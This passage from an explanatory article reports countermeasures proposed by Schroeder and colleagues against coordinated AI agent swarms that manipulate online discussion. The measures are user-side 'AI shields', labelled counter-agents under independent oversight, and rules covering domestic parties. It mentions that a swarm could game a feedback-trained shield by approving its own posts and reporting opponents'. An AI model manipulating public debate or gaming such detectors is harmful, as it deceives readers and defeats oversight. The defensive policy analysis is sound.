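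Another proposal is to give users optional "AI shields", which label posts that probably come from a swarm and let readers hide them. A mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken suspension because the post stays online. But the shields would learn from users' feedback, and Schroeder and colleagues note that a swarm could vote to approve its own posts and report those of its opponents.

Their most contentious suggestion is to answer swarms with openly labelled AI agents that post accurate information. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, since a government could use such agents to drown out critics. They would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They would also limit the agents to cases of verified manipulation, because a flood of defensive bots could drown out people as the original campaign did.

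Politics may be the largest obstacle to these measures, because some politicians would have to vote for rules that restrict their own campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic politicians and parties are among the most prolific sources of misleading content, and therefore want the safeguards to cover parties, officeholders and their contractors. An observatory that investigated only foreign accounts would be easier to set up, but it would miss domestic campaigns, such as one run by a construction firm that wants a bypass built.
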